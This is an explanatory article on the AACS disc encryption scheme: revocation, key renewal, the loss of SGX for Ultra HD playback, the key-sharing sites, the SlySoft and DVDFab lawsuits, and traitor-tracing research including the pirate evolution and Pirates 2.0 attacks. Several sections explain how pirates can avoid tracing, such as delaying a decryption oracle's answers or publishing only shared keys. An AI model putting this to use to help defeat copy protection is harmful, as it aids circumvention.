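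Some customers may never have learned why they needed an update. Another reader of Princeton CITP's blog found a slip of paper from Warner in a Blu-ray set of the BBC series *Planet Earth*. It said that the disc might be newer than the player, which might therefore need an update "to ensure the best possible viewing experience". The text the reader copied out didn't mention keys or revocation.

### Players that their owners can't easily update

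If hackers extract the keys of one living-room player, AACS LA can revoke that player without affecting any other owner. Revocation is harder when the hackers have a method that works on every unit of a popular model. The MKB has room to revoke each player as its keys come into use, but AACS LA would have to identify each one first, and the hackers would only have to buy another.

AACS LA could also revoke the whole model, which takes very little space if all its players are in one branch of the tree. Every owner would then lose access to new discs. Owners who couldn't install new keys would lose it permanently and have to replace players that otherwise still worked. Even where players can receive new keys, the manufacturer must also fix the security flaw, as with software, and some flaws are in the hardware. There seems to be no public record of AACS LA revoking a whole living-room model.

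AACS protects the two types of player differently to avoid this choice. The EFF's slides, which the Chaos Computer Club published, describe the two approaches as tamper-resistant hardware and proactive renewal, which is mostly for software. Hardware players also need the Key Conversion Data, so a method that exposes the device keys of an entire model doesn't immediately produce a copying program for ordinary computers. AACS LA therefore has less reason to revoke the model.

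### Revocation as routine maintenance

Under the 2022 licence, AACS LA revokes shared keys in the first regularly scheduled MKB that comes at least 17 months after it delivered them to the manufacturer, even if nobody has misused them.

The 17 months start with the delivery of the keys, not with the sale of the program. If the manufacturer takes three months to finish a program and a copy then spends six months in a shop, the buyer may need new keys only eight months after buying it.

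The PlayStation 3 manual page *Renewing the AACS encryption key* describes renewal as routine maintenance. The key expires after 12 to 18 months, and updating the system software renews it automatically. The manual adds that the key may also need renewing at other times. That would cover an early revocation after a leak, which looks the same to the owner as a scheduled renewal.

AACS LA's book on common elements notes that an old version of a player with proactive renewal will commonly have been revoked. The player can then offer an update, and the 2022 licence rules out update methods that would be "unduly burdensome" for users.

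Routine key updates make shared keys much less harmful to innocent users. The manufacturer has to keep its update system working, and users have already gone through the process before an emergency. The more copies get new keys promptly, the fewer AACS LA locks out when it revokes the old ones.

But regular updates also give hackers regular access to new keys. *Full AACSess*, the abstract of a talk at the Chaos Computer Club's 2023 congress, describes how AACS LA quickly revoked leaked keys while hackers kept extracting new ones from sources such as software updates and PlayStation 3 firmware. Hackers receive every update along with all other users, so renewal works only if each update is harder to analyse than they expect.

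Scheduled expiry also makes the owner dependent on the manufacturer. Readers of Princeton CITP's blog asked in 2007 what would happen if a manufacturer went out of business or left the market. The manufacturer's program would stop playing new discs within about a year and a half of the last delivery of keys, or soon after, even if nobody had attacked it.

### Ultra HD Blu-ray and the loss of SGX

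Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format launched in 2015, came with a new version of AACS and stricter rules for computers. According to the abstract of the 2023 talk, AACS LA kept the specification confidential and required stronger security measures. In a notice on its forum, CyberLink said that a licensed software player had to protect video during playback with a hardware-enforced method, and that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) were the only one available.

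SGX is a processor feature that creates an enclave, an area of memory that other programs and even the operating system can't read. Reading keys from a running player's memory, the method used against WinDVD, should therefore fail if the player runs inside an enclave. SGX also supports attestation, a signed proof of the chip's identity and of the software it runs.

The protection seems to have held for some time. Thinkst's *Full AACSess* (2023), another abstract of the same talk, says that almost nothing had been made public about the new version's vulnerabilities, or even its algorithms, and attributes this largely to SGX. The talk described practical side-channel attacks on SGX, which infer secrets from a computation's timing or physical effects.

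Intel, however, removed SGX from its Core processors starting with the 11th generation. Intel confirms in a support article, last reviewed in April 2022, that computers with these processors can't play Ultra HD discs. CyberLink's *Why can’t I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* warned that older computers could lose playback too, because new Intel drivers might drop support for SGX. CyberLink had concluded that supporting newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was no longer feasible.

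In November 2023, CyberLink ended support for Ultra HD playback in PowerDVD 20, 21 and 22 and in the subscription version, PowerDVD 365. According to a forum post quoted by BijouMan (2023), PowerDVD was the only Windows program that had supported the format.

Intel and CyberLink attributed the loss of Ultra HD playback to the processors' lack of SGX, not to a leaked key or a revocation by AACS LA. The loss was still worse for users than the 2007 revocation. WinDVD's customers could restore playback with a free download, but owners of 11th-generation processors had no update to install. Revoking device keys also leaves older discs playable, while a computer without SGX can't play any Ultra HD disc, including those the owner bought years ago.

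The advice to users was also the opposite of that in 2007, when Corel told its customers to update as soon as possible. CyberLink suggested that people who wanted to keep watching Ultra HD discs stay with processors from the 7th to the 10th generation, and check that a new driver or version of Windows still supported SGX before installing it. Ordinary Blu-ray discs were unaffected, and Intel still listed them as supported on the newer processors in September 2024.

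## Sharing the keys of films instead of the keys of players

The hacker who posted WinDVD's device key in 2007 named the program, so AACS LA knew what to revoke. A pirate can instead keep the device keys secret and publish a key from further down the chain. Such a key opens fewer discs, but AACS LA can learn less from it about the player that produced it.

| Published key | Players that could have produced it | What AACS LA can do on later discs |
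|---|---|---|
| Complete set of device keys | One, or all copies of a program that share the set | Revoke that leaf |
| Processing key | Every player in the group, possibly millions | Divide the players into different groups |
| Media key, volume unique key or title key | Every player that the disc's media key block (MKB) admits | Nothing aimed at the source |

### From one leaf to every player

A complete set of device keys belongs to one leaf of the tree, but several devices may share a single key from the set. In the eight-device tree, devices 0, 1, 2 and 3 all store the label of node 4-7. If a pirate published only that label, AACS LA could not tell which of the four devices it came from.

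All players in a group can compute the same processing key. Felten calculated that the key published in February 2007 could have come from 0.2 percent of all possible players. That figure helps AACS LA trace the key only if the players actually sold were spread over all 512 groups. A contributor to Financial Cryptography (2007), a security blog, thought that only one group was in use at the time. If so, every player on the market could have computed the key, and AACS LA learned nothing about which one it came from.

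Revocations make the groups smaller, but a block that revokes 1,000 scattered players needs about 1,280 groups, which still contain an average of 1.7 million leaves each. Traitors can therefore publish group keys at little risk to themselves. Cryptographers call this tactic Pirates 2.0.

AACS LA can make a leaked processing key useless on new discs without revoking any players, by dividing the same players into different groups. Princeton CITP therefore expected each future processing key to open only one or a few discs. Felten argued that if AACS LA had varied the groups from the beginning, the hacker would have had to publish many processing keys to open the same discs. AACS LA could then have looked for players that belonged to every group whose key was published.

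This kind of comparison doesn't work with media keys, volume unique keys or title keys, because they are the same for every player that the block doesn't revoke. AACS LA can tell from a leaked title key only that the source was not revoked on that disc, which is true of nearly every player in use.

### Nobody to revoke

Suppose a pirate extracts one player's device keys, keeps them secret, and publishes only the volume unique key of each new film. AACS LA could revoke the player by adding about 27 bytes to each new disc, but only if it knew which of some two billion leaves to exclude. If it guesses wrong, an innocent owner loses access to new discs and the leak continues. A new MKB that doesn't revoke the pirate's player won't help, because that player can still process it.

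The designers had warning of this a year before the first discs went on sale. Independent Security Evaluators' *Content Protection for Optical Media* (2005) concluded that AACS had no effective response to someone who obtained a film's volume or title keys, and argued that an attacker who prevents tracing effectively neutralises revocation. The firm was evaluating a technology that another company wanted to add to AACS, but this part of its argument follows directly from how the keys work.

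AACS LA may still find the source in other ways. In January 2007, the hackers openly named the programs they had used. AACS LA might also infiltrate a group of pirates, although a reader of Freedom to Tinker noted that revoking the player would then reveal the infiltration. If keys for new films stop appearing when one program's old device keys expire in a routine renewal, that program is a likely source. But pirates who have extracted keys from several players can switch to another and leave no gap.

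A website that decrypts headers on request, which cryptographers call a decryption oracle, is easier to trace. Users upload a disc's header, and the operator uses secret device keys to find the title key. As the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman explained on Felten's blog, AACS LA can submit a phony header that only about half of all players can decrypt and see whether it gets an answer. If each test halves the number of suspects, 31 tests are enough to find one leaf among 2^31.

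The operator can defend the site by delaying the answers. With a delay of two weeks, 31 successive tests would take more than a year. A reader of Felten's blog pointed out that the operator could use the delay to detect phony headers by comparing each header with what other people had uploaded for the same film. Pirates who publish keys only for discs they have bought in shops avoid the problem, since they never process a header that AACS LA has sent them.

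### One extraction serves everyone

Sharing keys takes little effort because only one person has to extract the key of each film. If a film sells a million discs, the other owners can each download the 16-byte key. Downloading a 25-gigabyte disc instead would mean transferring about 1.6 billion times as much data. Felten observed that extraction also becomes easier with practice, because an engineer who has found the keys of a few films knows where to look for the next and can eventually automate the search.

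The pirates' work therefore grows with the number of films, not the number of users. A shared database makes the work easier because contributors can divide the films among themselves. A program can then fetch a disc's key from the database, so the user doesn't need to understand cryptography.

However, a film's key is useful only to someone who has the disc or a copy of its encrypted contents, so the databases mainly help people who own or rent discs and want to copy them or play them on unlicensed equipment. One of Felten's readers doubted that this mattered much to piracy, because most people wanted to download films that others had already decrypted. Closing the databases would therefore inconvenience disc owners more than downloaders.

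Studios could reduce the value of each published key by changing the title key between pressings. Another reader suggested a new key for every 10,000 discs. A film that sold a million discs would then have 100 keys, each of which would open only one disc in a hundred. But the studio would have to encrypt the film again and pay for a new master each time. Changing only the MKB or the volume ID wouldn't avoid this expense, because the old title key would still decrypt the film. The pirates would need only 100 contributors, whose keys would take up 1.6 kilobytes.

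### From volunteers to a commercial service

The first public program for decrypting HD DVDs appeared in December 2006 and contained no keys. Felten predicted that somebody would build an online database of keys and a program that looked them up. Within days, two websites claimed to have keys for about fifty HD DVDs, roughly a third of the titles on sale at Amazon. At least some of the keys worked. Felten's readers said there was already a program that fetched keys from one of the sites.

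They also corrected Felten by pointing out that the sites were publishing volume unique keys, not title keys. A disc can have several title keys, and its volume unique key decrypts all of them, so the volume unique key is more convenient to share. According to Stereophile, AACS LA confirmed on 24 January 2007 that "title keys" had appeared on public websites.

Over the following year, the work moved from volunteers to a company. By the time there were four generations of AACS keys, Freedom to Tinker described SlySoft as the leader, with more polished software than the hackers who had collaborated by email and on forums. AnyDVD later relied on a server for some Blu-ray discs, which required access to an "Online Protection Database", according to CIO's *Blu-ray cracking software makers are giving up*.

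A server also solves a problem that SlySoft had in 2007, when AACS LA could examine AnyDVD to find out which player's key was inside. If a company extracts keys on its own computers and sends customers only what they need for a particular film, its device keys stay on those computers. But customers then depend on the company, and CIO warned that AnyDVD owners could lose the ability to copy some discs if the database shut down.

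### More keys, or different keys

Naor and colleagues had anticipated that pirates might distribute a session key over a channel with little capacity, such as a label or a bootlegged CD. They proposed encrypting different parts of a film with different session keys, so that pirates would have to distribute more data. Each session key requires its own header entry for every group in the cover, so using *l* session keys makes the header *l* times as long.

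Adding session keys takes up more space on the disc than in the list a pirate must send. With *m* groups and 16-byte keys, each additional session key adds 16*m* bytes to the header and 16 bytes to the pirate's list. If a studio gave up a tenth of a 25-gigabyte disc to headers with 1,250 groups, it could use 125,000 session keys, and the complete list would take up 2 megabytes. A list that long might have hindered somebody copying keys from a label, but a website could easily distribute it.

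The session keys must also be independent of each other. An AACS disc with several title keys doesn't meet this condition, because one volume unique key decrypts them all.

Another answer is to give different players different keys, so that leaked keys from several films could together identify one player. The disc must then hold several versions of parts of the film, so that each key has something to decrypt. Making a separate disc for each customer would be too expensive, and Jin and Lotspiech ruled out having players add the differences because a compromised player can't be trusted to mark its own output.

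This is the only one of these measures that gives AACS LA a leaf to revoke. But pirates can still publish the keys to the parts that are the same for everyone. Independent Security Evaluators thought a copy missing 10 to 30 seconds in short pieces might lose little of its value.

Independent Security Evaluators favoured Self-Protecting Digital Content, a technology from Cryptography Research that is the basis of BD+, Blu-ray's additional protection layer. Each disc carries a small program that runs in the player and can take part in decrypting the film. Studios can write a new program for each release, so an attack on one film doesn't automatically work on the next. The firm considered this protection temporary, but worthwhile because piracy does the most financial damage in the first few weeks after release. The protection makes the first copy harder to produce, but doesn't prevent the person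 who makes it from sharing the results.

### Suing the distributors

To take legal action, AACS LA needs to know who is distributing the keys, but not which player they came from. In 2007 a complaint under US copyright law led one of the early key sites to remove its program for fetching keys. But a demand to delete a key is hard to enforce once thousands of people have copied it. When AACS LA demanded that websites delete the published 16-byte processing key, users reposted it so widely that the news-sharing site Digg stopped removing it.

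A company with customers and a bank account is an easier target, but the case against SlySoft still took years. TorrentFreak's *Hollywood Escalates DVD Ripping Case to International Incident* (2016) reports that the case was referred to the criminal authorities in 2007. In 2014 a court in Antigua convicted SlySoft's owner on six charges and imposed a fine of $5,000 for each. That makes $30,000, but CIO reports a total of $11,000. The two figures would agree if the fines were in East Caribbean dollars, since 30,000 of those are worth about 11,000 US dollars.

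The owner's appeal suspended the convictions, and SlySoft kept selling AnyDVD. MESA, an entertainment industry association, quoted AACS LA's lawyer Bruce Turnbull as saying that SlySoft could move elsewhere, but that this would be disruptive because its owner had other businesses in Antigua. Two years earlier, Turnbull had told the US Copyright Office that AACS had resisted easy hacks, partly because of revocation, although copying was already easy for anyone willing to buy AnyDVD.

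In February 2016, AACS LA asked the US government to put Antigua on a watch list of countries with poor copyright enforcement. SlySoft closed within weeks, citing "recent regulatory requirements". TorrentFreak thought the request had probably contributed, but found no confirmation (*Popular Blu-Ray Ripping Software Shuts Down Following Legal Pressure*).

The closure alarmed the groups that put pirated films online. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Groups Fear Release Delays After AnyDVD Shutdown*, members said that other programs usually took two to three months longer than AnyDVD to support a new version of AACS. Such a delay would have protected many films through their most profitable weeks, which revocation had often failed to do. But by March, SlySoft's developers had returned under the name RedFox. Neowin's *AnyDVD lives on as RedFox rises from the ashes of SlySoft* reported that their new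 version of AnyDVD supported new discs and had its own online database.

RedFox remained in business until June 2024, when its website and email stopped working. A TorrentFreak report quoted in the forum thread *RedFox AnyStream and AnyDVD potentially shutdown* found no sign of enforcement action. There seems to be no public record of a court order that would explain the disappearance.

AACS LA's case against DVDFab, a competitor based in China, moved faster but achieved less. DVDFab didn't respond to the lawsuit, and on 4 March 2014 a federal judge in New York ordered the seizure of its domains and funds, according to Vice. DVDFab then argued that US copyright law didn't apply abroad. In 2015 the judge sided with AACS LA and extended the order to the new domains and services through which DVDFab was still selling its software, according to TorrentFreak's *U.S. Court Extends Global Shutdown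 of DVD Ripping Software* (2015).

TorrentFreak's *DVDFab Has Ignored Court's Shut Down Order, AACS Says* reports that AACS LA went back to court in May 2016 to ask for sanctions, complaining that DVDFab had ignored a permanent injunction. It isn't clear whether the court granted the request. An American judge can cut a foreign company off from domains and payments that pass through American firms, but has little power to stop its programmers from releasing the next version.

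## Tracing a captured decoder, and how pirates can outlast it

AACS LA can test a decoder, meaning a program or device that contains a player's keys, by feeding it specially prepared media key blocks and observing which ones it decrypts. It has nothing to test if it has only a list of film keys. Naor and colleagues designed a tracing procedure for this purpose along with their two tree schemes. The procedure treats the decoder as a black box, so the tracer looks only at its inputs and outputs. Taking the decoder apart might be faster, but pirates can make that difficult. Naor and colleagues cite DeCSS, whose code was very hard to analyse because a tamper-resistant software tool shielded it.

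### Replacing entries with noise

The tracer begins with a normal header and checks that the decoder can decrypt it. A decoder counts as working if it succeeds more often than some threshold, such as half the time. The tracer then replaces the session key with random noise in the first entry, then in the first two, and so on until every entry contains noise. At that point the decoder can't decrypt anything, so its success rate must have dropped at some step.

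If the decoder's success rate drops when the tracer replaces one group's entry with noise, the decoder must contain that group's key, because without the key it couldn't tell the real entry from noise. At least one traitor therefore belongs to that group. This works even if the pirates designed the decoder to detect tests. A decoder with two groups' keys could decrypt both entries and stop if the results differ, but its success rate would then drop at an entry for which it has the key, so the tracer would still identify a traitor's group.

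The tracer can test the middle of the list first, then repeat this within the half with the larger drop. This finds the group among 1,000 entries in about ten steps.

The tracer next splits the group into two groups of roughly equal size. The scheme must allow this for any group of more than one device, a requirement Naor and colleagues call the bifurcation property. In complete subtree, a branch splits exactly in half. In subset difference, the group "0-7 except 2" splits into {4,5,6,7} and {0,1,3}, and the larger part of a split never contains more than two thirds of the group's devices. The tracer then replaces the old group in the header with the two new ones and starts again.

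In the eight-device tree with complete subtree, a pirate decoder might contain all four keys of device 2. The tracer starts with one group, 0-7, and splits it into 0-3 and 4-7. The decoder fails when the entry for 0-3 contains noise, so the tracer splits 0-3, and then 2-3. After three splits, device 2 is alone in its group, and the tracer revokes it.

But suppose the decoder contains only the key for 0-3. When the tracer splits that group into 0-1 and 2-3, the decoder stops working, while all eight players can still decrypt. The tracer can therefore disable the decoder by using the new cover on future discs. But it doesn't know which of the devices 0 to 3 is the traitor, and it can't learn any more from the decoder. Naor and colleagues accepted this outcome. Their procedure guarantees that the tracer either finds a traitor or makes the decoder useless.

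Every split also lengthens the header. With *t* traitors among *N* devices, the cover can grow to about t log(N/t) groups. Naor and colleagues added a step that merges groups no longer under suspicion. With the subset difference method, this keeps the total below 5t. For 100 traitors among 2^31 devices, the maximum falls from about 2,400 groups to 499.

Merging the two halves of a split group can revive a decoder that the split had disabled. The tracer must therefore keep every decoder it has captured and test them all whenever the cover changes.

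### What the tracer has to assume

The procedure assumes that the tracer can reset the decoder after each test, that the decoder keeps no record of earlier tests, and that it doesn't lock up when it detects a test. Naor and colleagues considered these assumptions reasonable for software, because the tracer can run the program in a simulated computer and restore its original state at any time.

Pirates can try to violate the assumptions that tracing relies on. *A Multi-Key Pirate Decoder Against Traitor Tracing Schemes* (Wu et al., 2010) describes decoders that crash the tracer's computer, release a virus, or erase their own keys. Running the decoder in a virtual machine offers some protection against all of these, since the tracer can discard the damaged copy and start a fresh one. A hardware decoder that erases its keys is harder to trace, because the tracer needs another unit for each failed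 attempt.

All three assumptions can fail for a program that relies on a server, as later versions of AnyDVD did for some discs. AACS LA can copy the program, but it can't reset the server, whose operator can record every request and refuse suspicious ones.

### How many tests?

A decoder with a single traitor's complete keys is quick to trace. In a complete subtree with 2^31 leaves, the tracer needs 31 splits and a few tests per split.

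Decoders that combine many traitors' keys take much longer to trace. If a decoder has the keys of 100 traitors and picks one at random for each disc, replacing one traitor's entry lowers its success rate by only about one percentage point. To detect this, the tracer has to repeat the same test thousands of times. With *m* groups in the header, finding one guilty group takes on the order of m² log m tests, and more traitors mean more groups and more rounds.

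Jin and Lotspiech put the total number of tests for *T* traitors at about T³ log T and gave the counts below. The right-hand column assumes the tests run one after another, at one a minute.

| Traitors whose keys are in the decoder | Tests | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 6 weeks |
| 50 | 15 million | 29 years |
| 100 | 100 million | 190 years |
| 200 | 1 billion | 1,900 years |

Jin and Lotspiech also assumed one minute per test, but converted the 100 million tests into 15 years, which is too low by a factor of almost 13. Fifteen years would be right if each test took 4.7 seconds, or if there were 8 million tests. The mistake may come from the formula, because 100³ × log 100 is about 6.6 million, and that many tests would take roughly 13 years.

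Most of the tests can run in parallel because they repeat the same header to measure a success rate. A tracer with 1,000 copies of a pirate program could therefore finish the 100 million tests in about ten weeks. Jin and Lotspiech mention this possibility but expect the equipment to be expensive.

It is also unclear why pirates would have 100 sets of device keys to combine. The 2007 hackers attacked a handful of software players, each with one shared set. With 1,000 copies of the program, tracing ten sets would take about an hour. So the number of tests was probably not a serious obstacle to tracing the copying programs AACS LA faced.

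A tracer can also learn more from each test. The patent *System, method, and service for tracing traitors from content protection circumvention devices* describes a tracer that keeps a statistical model of the decoder's contents and can revise it after each response. Jin and Lotspiech reduced the number of tests needed for 100 traitors to about 600 by using 1,024 variants of a film, so that each test has up to 1,024 possible results instead of two.

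### One stolen key set, many decoders

The pirate who made the decoder with only the key for 0-3 may have all of device 2's keys and have put in just one. After AACS LA disables that decoder, the pirate could release another with the next key.

At the CRYPTO conference in 2007, Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu, in *Pirate Evolution*, analysed this strategy and gave it its name. The pirate starts with the keys of a few traitors and releases decoders one at a time. Each new decoder must work with the header that disabled all its predecessors. With complete subtree and the keys of device 2, the pirate can release four:

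| Decoder | Key inside | Cover after AACS LA disables the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0-7 | {0-3}, {4-7} |
| 2 | 0-3 | {0-1}, {2-3}, {4-7} |
| 3 | 2-3 | {0-1}, {2}, {3}, {4-7} |
| 4 | 2 | {0-1}, {3}, {4-7} |

Only the fourth decoder identifies the traitor. The pirate can also include the old keys in each new version, so it still decrypts the discs that earlier versions could.

Revocation and tracing still work during the attack. AACS LA disables every decoder it captures, and a revoked device can't decrypt new discs. The pirate gains time because AACS LA has to respond several times to a single theft. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu call a scheme immune if the pirate can't produce more decoders than there are traitors. They proved that immunity is possible, but their example is the scheme with a separate header entry for every permitted device.

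With a second traitor, the number of decoders depends on where the two traitors are in the tree. A pirate with the keys of devices 2 and 5, which are in opposite halves, has seven different keys to use up. If the traitors are the neighbours 2 and 3, the pirate has only five, because the two devices share all their keys except the last.

In a complete subtree scheme with *N* leaves, a pirate with *t* well-placed traitors can produce at least t log(N/t) decoders. In a subset difference scheme, the pirate can produce at least t log N, for up to log N traitors. With ten traitors and 2^31 leaves, that is about 277 decoders for complete subtree and 310 for subset difference.

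Subset difference lets the pirate last longer because it merges groups of players to keep its header short. Suppose the pirate has used up device 2's keys and AACS LA has revoked that device. With complete subtree, the cover is now {0-1}, {3} and {4-7}, and the pirate has to continue with device 5's key for 4-7. With subset difference, AACS LA merges the remaining players into the single group "0-7 except 2". Device 5 can compute that group's key, so the pirate can start again near the top of the tree.

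The order in which the pirate uses the traitors' keys also matters in subset difference. If the pirate starts with the wrong traitor, tracing can leave another traitor alone in a small branch, where its keys last for fewer decoders. In complete subtree, the order doesn't change the total number of decoders.

Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu applied their result to AACS. If all 2^31 leaves start in one group, each traitor can yield up to 31 decoders. If AACS LA has first divided the tree into 256 parts, the number falls to 23. For the 512 trees of 22 levels that AACS seems to use, the same calculation gives 22.

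That would still be a serious problem at the pace of 2007. If AACS LA needed 98 days for each of 22 decoders, as it did for the first processing key, and the pirate released the next one as soon as the new discs appeared, one player's keys would last almost six years.

### Splitting faster

AACS LA can shorten the series by splitting the suspect group into many parts instead of two. Suppose it begins with 512 trees, and a captured decoder contains a key from one of them. AACS LA could divide that tree's four million leaves into 2,048 groups of 2,048. The next decoder would narrow the search to one of these groups, which AACS LA could divide into individual leaves so that the third decoder would identify the player.

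Jin, Lotspiech and Pehlivanoglu (2010), in *Defending against the pirate evolution attack*, presented a defence for subset difference that trades revocation efficiency for resistance to the attack. They reported that AACS uses it. Phan and Trinh (2011), in *Identity-Based Trace and Revoke Schemes*, explain that the method splits each group into many smaller ones. To limit a traitor to *b* decoders, the header may need on the order of N^(1/b) groups, because *b* steps must narrow the search from *N* leaves to one. Each step therefore has to divide the number of suspects by N^(1/b).

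For 2^31 leaves and 21 bytes per group, and ignoring constant factors, this gives:

| Maximum number of decoders per traitor | Groups | Space in the header |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 215 | 4.5 kilobytes |
| 3 | 1,290 | 27 kilobytes |
| 2 | 46,000 | 1 megabyte |
| 1 | 2.1 billion | 45 gigabytes |

A Blu-ray disc has plenty of room for a longer header, so the loss of efficiency that Phan and Trinh consider serious matters less there than in a scheme that needs short headers. Limiting a traitor to three decoders takes about as much space as 1,000 ordinary revocations, although several traitors in different parts of the tree would need more. Complete immunity would require a header with an entry for every leaf, which would not fit on a single-layer disc.

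The defence also weakens the case for subset difference. *On the Effects of Pirate Evolution on the Design of Digital Content Distribution Systems* (Kiayias, 2011) compared versions of subset difference and complete subtree modified to resist pirate evolution. Complete subtree was the better choice for many parameters relevant in practice. This is plausible because the main advantage of subset difference is that a few very large groups can cover nearly all the players, and the defence has to avoid such groups. Subset difference still requires each player to store hundreds of labels, compared with about 30 keys for complete subtree.

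### Pirates 2.0: publishing only what many devices share

Pirate evolution requires a pirate who has collected the traitors' complete keys. In Pirates 2.0, an attack that Billet and Phan described in *Traitors Collaborating in Public* (2009), a large number of volunteers instead each publish a few keys from their own players, choosing only keys that many other players also have. Anybody can build a decoder from the published keys, and the volunteers don't have to know or trust each other.

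One measure of a volunteer's anonymity is the number of devices that could have published exactly the same keys by following the same public instructions. If only one device could have, the authority knows who the volunteer is.

In the eight-device subset difference tree, two volunteers can expose the key of every group of the form "0-7 except ...". The owner of device 0 publishes the label of node 4-7 from the labelling that starts at the root, and the owner of device 5 publishes the label of node 0-3 from the same labelling. Anyone can then compute the keys from these labels. Four devices store each of these two labels. To exclude the pirates from new messages, the sender has to replace the groups that start at the root with smaller groups that cover the same devices.

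The same thing happens on a larger scale in a big tree. If volunteers publish the labels from the upper levels, the sender can use only small groups and needs a very long header. Billet and Phan calculated how many volunteers it takes to force the sender to use about *ρ* groups when few devices are revoked. If volunteers come forward at random, it takes about *ρ* log *ρ*, because many will have only keys that others have already published. If a website lists the keys still missing, about *ρ* volunteers are enough. In subset difference, at least *N*/2*ρ* devices hold the keys that each of these volunteers publishes.

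The sender can always defeat the resulting decoder by making the groups small enough. Earlier research assumed that pirates want a decoder that works on nearly everything, but Billet and Phan argued that an imperfect one is good enough. For instance, a decoder that fails only on discs with a header larger than a gigabyte would still be very useful to pirates.

For AACS, they assumed a header of at most one megabyte, since the specification recommends a buffer of that size and devices such as disc replicators often reserve no more. They concluded that "some thousand" volunteers would be enough, each hidden among about a million others. But they mistakenly calculated with about 3,100 entries, when a megabyte holds about 50,000 at 21 bytes each. With the correct figure, their formulas give roughly 50,000 volunteers with coordination and more than half a million without it. Each volunteer would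 be hidden among about 21,000 leaves, but fewer real players, because many leaves are unused.

Finding 50,000 suitable volunteers would be hard because they would need players in tens of thousands of different places in the tree. A thousand WinDVD users would count as only one volunteer, because they shared their keys. Most of the players would have to be living-room models, and each volunteer would have to extract the keys from one. Anonymity would protect volunteers from being caught, but it would not make the extraction easier.

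AACS LA could try to disrupt the collection by publishing false keys. Billet and Phan replied that a traitor could use a legitimate player to check the contributions. The "verify media key" record on AACS discs makes this check even easier.

Tracing schemes based on codes, in which each device gets one key from each of many positions, are also vulnerable. Billet and Phan estimated that about 130,000 volunteers could defeat a scheme for four billion users that was designed to withstand 30 colluding traitors. Each volunteer would be hidden among a few thousand users.

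### Making shared keys risky to publish

The attack depends on volunteers knowing that many others have the same key. *Fighting Pirates 2.0* (D'Arco and Perez del Pozo, 2011) examines several ways to remove that certainty, starting with two modifications of the complete subtree scheme.

One option is to number the keys at random, so that a device's owner can't tell whether a key belongs to a large branch or a small one. Owners could still find out by comparing which keys decrypted which messages, though they would have to trust each other's reports. The mathematical guarantee of anonymity would also be gone.

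The other is to create several keys for each node and give each device one of them at random. With four keys per node, a volunteer who publishes one key is hidden among a quarter as many devices. The reduction multiplies with each level, so a volunteer who publishes keys from five levels would be hidden among only about a thousandth as many. The header becomes up to four times as long, because the sender has to encrypt the session key under all four keys of each node it uses. The sender could also give a key to just one or a few devices as a trap.

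D'Arco and Perez del Pozo also designed a hybrid scheme that combines the tree with an older method based on polynomials. Phan and Trinh point out that it is less efficient than the original tree schemes and, unlike them, withstands only a limited number of traitors.

Phan and Trinh proposed a more radical solution that resists the known forms of both attacks. In their scheme, each device has a single key, for its own leaf, and can't derive the key of any larger group from it. Anyone can convert a header entry for a branch into an entry for a smaller branch or a leaf within it, so each permitted device converts the entry for its branch into one that its own key can decrypt. A traitor therefore has no shared key to publish, and publishing the device's only key would identify the device.

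The scheme uses public-key encryption, and its header is log N times as long as that of complete subtree. For 1,000 revocations among 2^31 devices, the header would have on the order of 650,000 elements, compared with an average of about 1,250 entries for subset difference. Phan and Trinh considered only pirates who need a complete key to decrypt an entry, and left open how to stop pirates who combine partial information about several keys.

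### Did pirates use either attack?

There seems to be no public record of either attack being used against AACS. The processing key published in February 2007 did belong to a whole group of players, as in Pirates 2.0, but it came from a hacker rather than a crowd of volunteers.

SlySoft used its reserve key when an evolving pirate would have, but the key apparently came from a different player, which would make this the ordinary case where one new traitor yields one new decoder. SlySoft could also have spread a single player's keys across several versions of AnyDVD, and outsiders would have had no easy way to tell.

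Pirates had little need for such methods as long as they could keep extracting new keys from software updates. They could also publish films or film keys instead of decoders. Kiayias and Pehlivanoglu's *Tracing and Revoking Pirate Rebroadcasts* (2009) observes that this defeats any tracing method that has to interact with a decoder.

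## Giving each player a slightly different film: sequence keys and the unified media key block

To make leaked films and film keys traceable to a player, AACS stores several versions of a few short scenes on the disc. Each version has its own watermark and its own key, and a player can decrypt only one version of each scene. In Felten's simplified example, a scene has eight versions, so each leaked scene cuts the number of suspects to about an eighth. (Discs didn't have to use this feature.)

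### Fifteen scenes in sixteen versions

AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Blu-ray Disc Pre-recorded Book* (2012) provides for 15 such scenes with 16 versions each, which takes 240 keys. The disc also holds 256 playlists. Each playlist puts the pieces of the film in order and includes one version of each of the 15 scenes, so there are 256 versions of the whole film.

Jin and Lotspiech suggested scenes of two seconds. A film needs one version of each scene anyway, so the disc has to store 15 extra versions of each of 15 scenes, or 450 seconds of additional video. That is about 6 percent of a two-hour film, and the studios had limited the extra video to 10 percent of the disc.

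Early AACS players find their version with sequence keys, a second set of secrets. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System (AACS) Pre-recorded Video Book* (2012) describes a table with 256 columns, up to 65,536 rows and a different key in each cell. Every player has one key from each column. The disc carries a sequence key block alongside the media key block (MKB), and the player uses both:

1. It computes the media key from the MKB as usual.
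2. It combines the media key with one of its sequence keys and decrypts the entry for its row in the sequence key block. The last ten bits of the result are its variant number, from 0 to 1,023, which determines its playlist.
3. It combines the result with the media key to get a media key variant.
4. From the media key variant and the volume ID, it computes a key that decrypts the keys of its 15 scenes.

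The ordinary title key, the same for all players, decrypts the rest of the film. There are four times as many variants as playlists, so a leaked key from the fourth step can narrow the search further than a leaked film can.

Keys are also more reliable evidence than watermarks, which pirates can try to remove. As Felten noted, altering a key makes part of the film unreadable. For films, the designers had to assume that pirates with two versions of a scene could publish either one but couldn't produce a third valid one.

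Players that share device keys also share sequence keys. AACS LA could therefore have traced a film leaked from one copy of WinDVD to that version of the program, but not to the particular copy. It would still have known which keys to revoke.

### An inner code and an outer code

With 256 versions of a film, AACS LA can only trace a leaked copy to one of 256 groups of players. To find a single player, it has to combine leaks from several films. Jin and Lotspiech's design does this with two codes, or rules for assigning versions.

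The inner code works within a film. Each of 15 scenes has 16 versions, which allows more than a quintillion combinations. The code uses 256 of them, chosen so that any two versions of the film differ in at least 14 scenes.

The outer code works across a series of films. In the designers' example, it is a table of 255 films by 256 versions, and each player has a key for one version of each film. If both codes are Reed-Solomon codes, a type of error-correcting code, the table has room for 256^4 (about 4.3 billion) players, and any two of them get the same version of at most three films.

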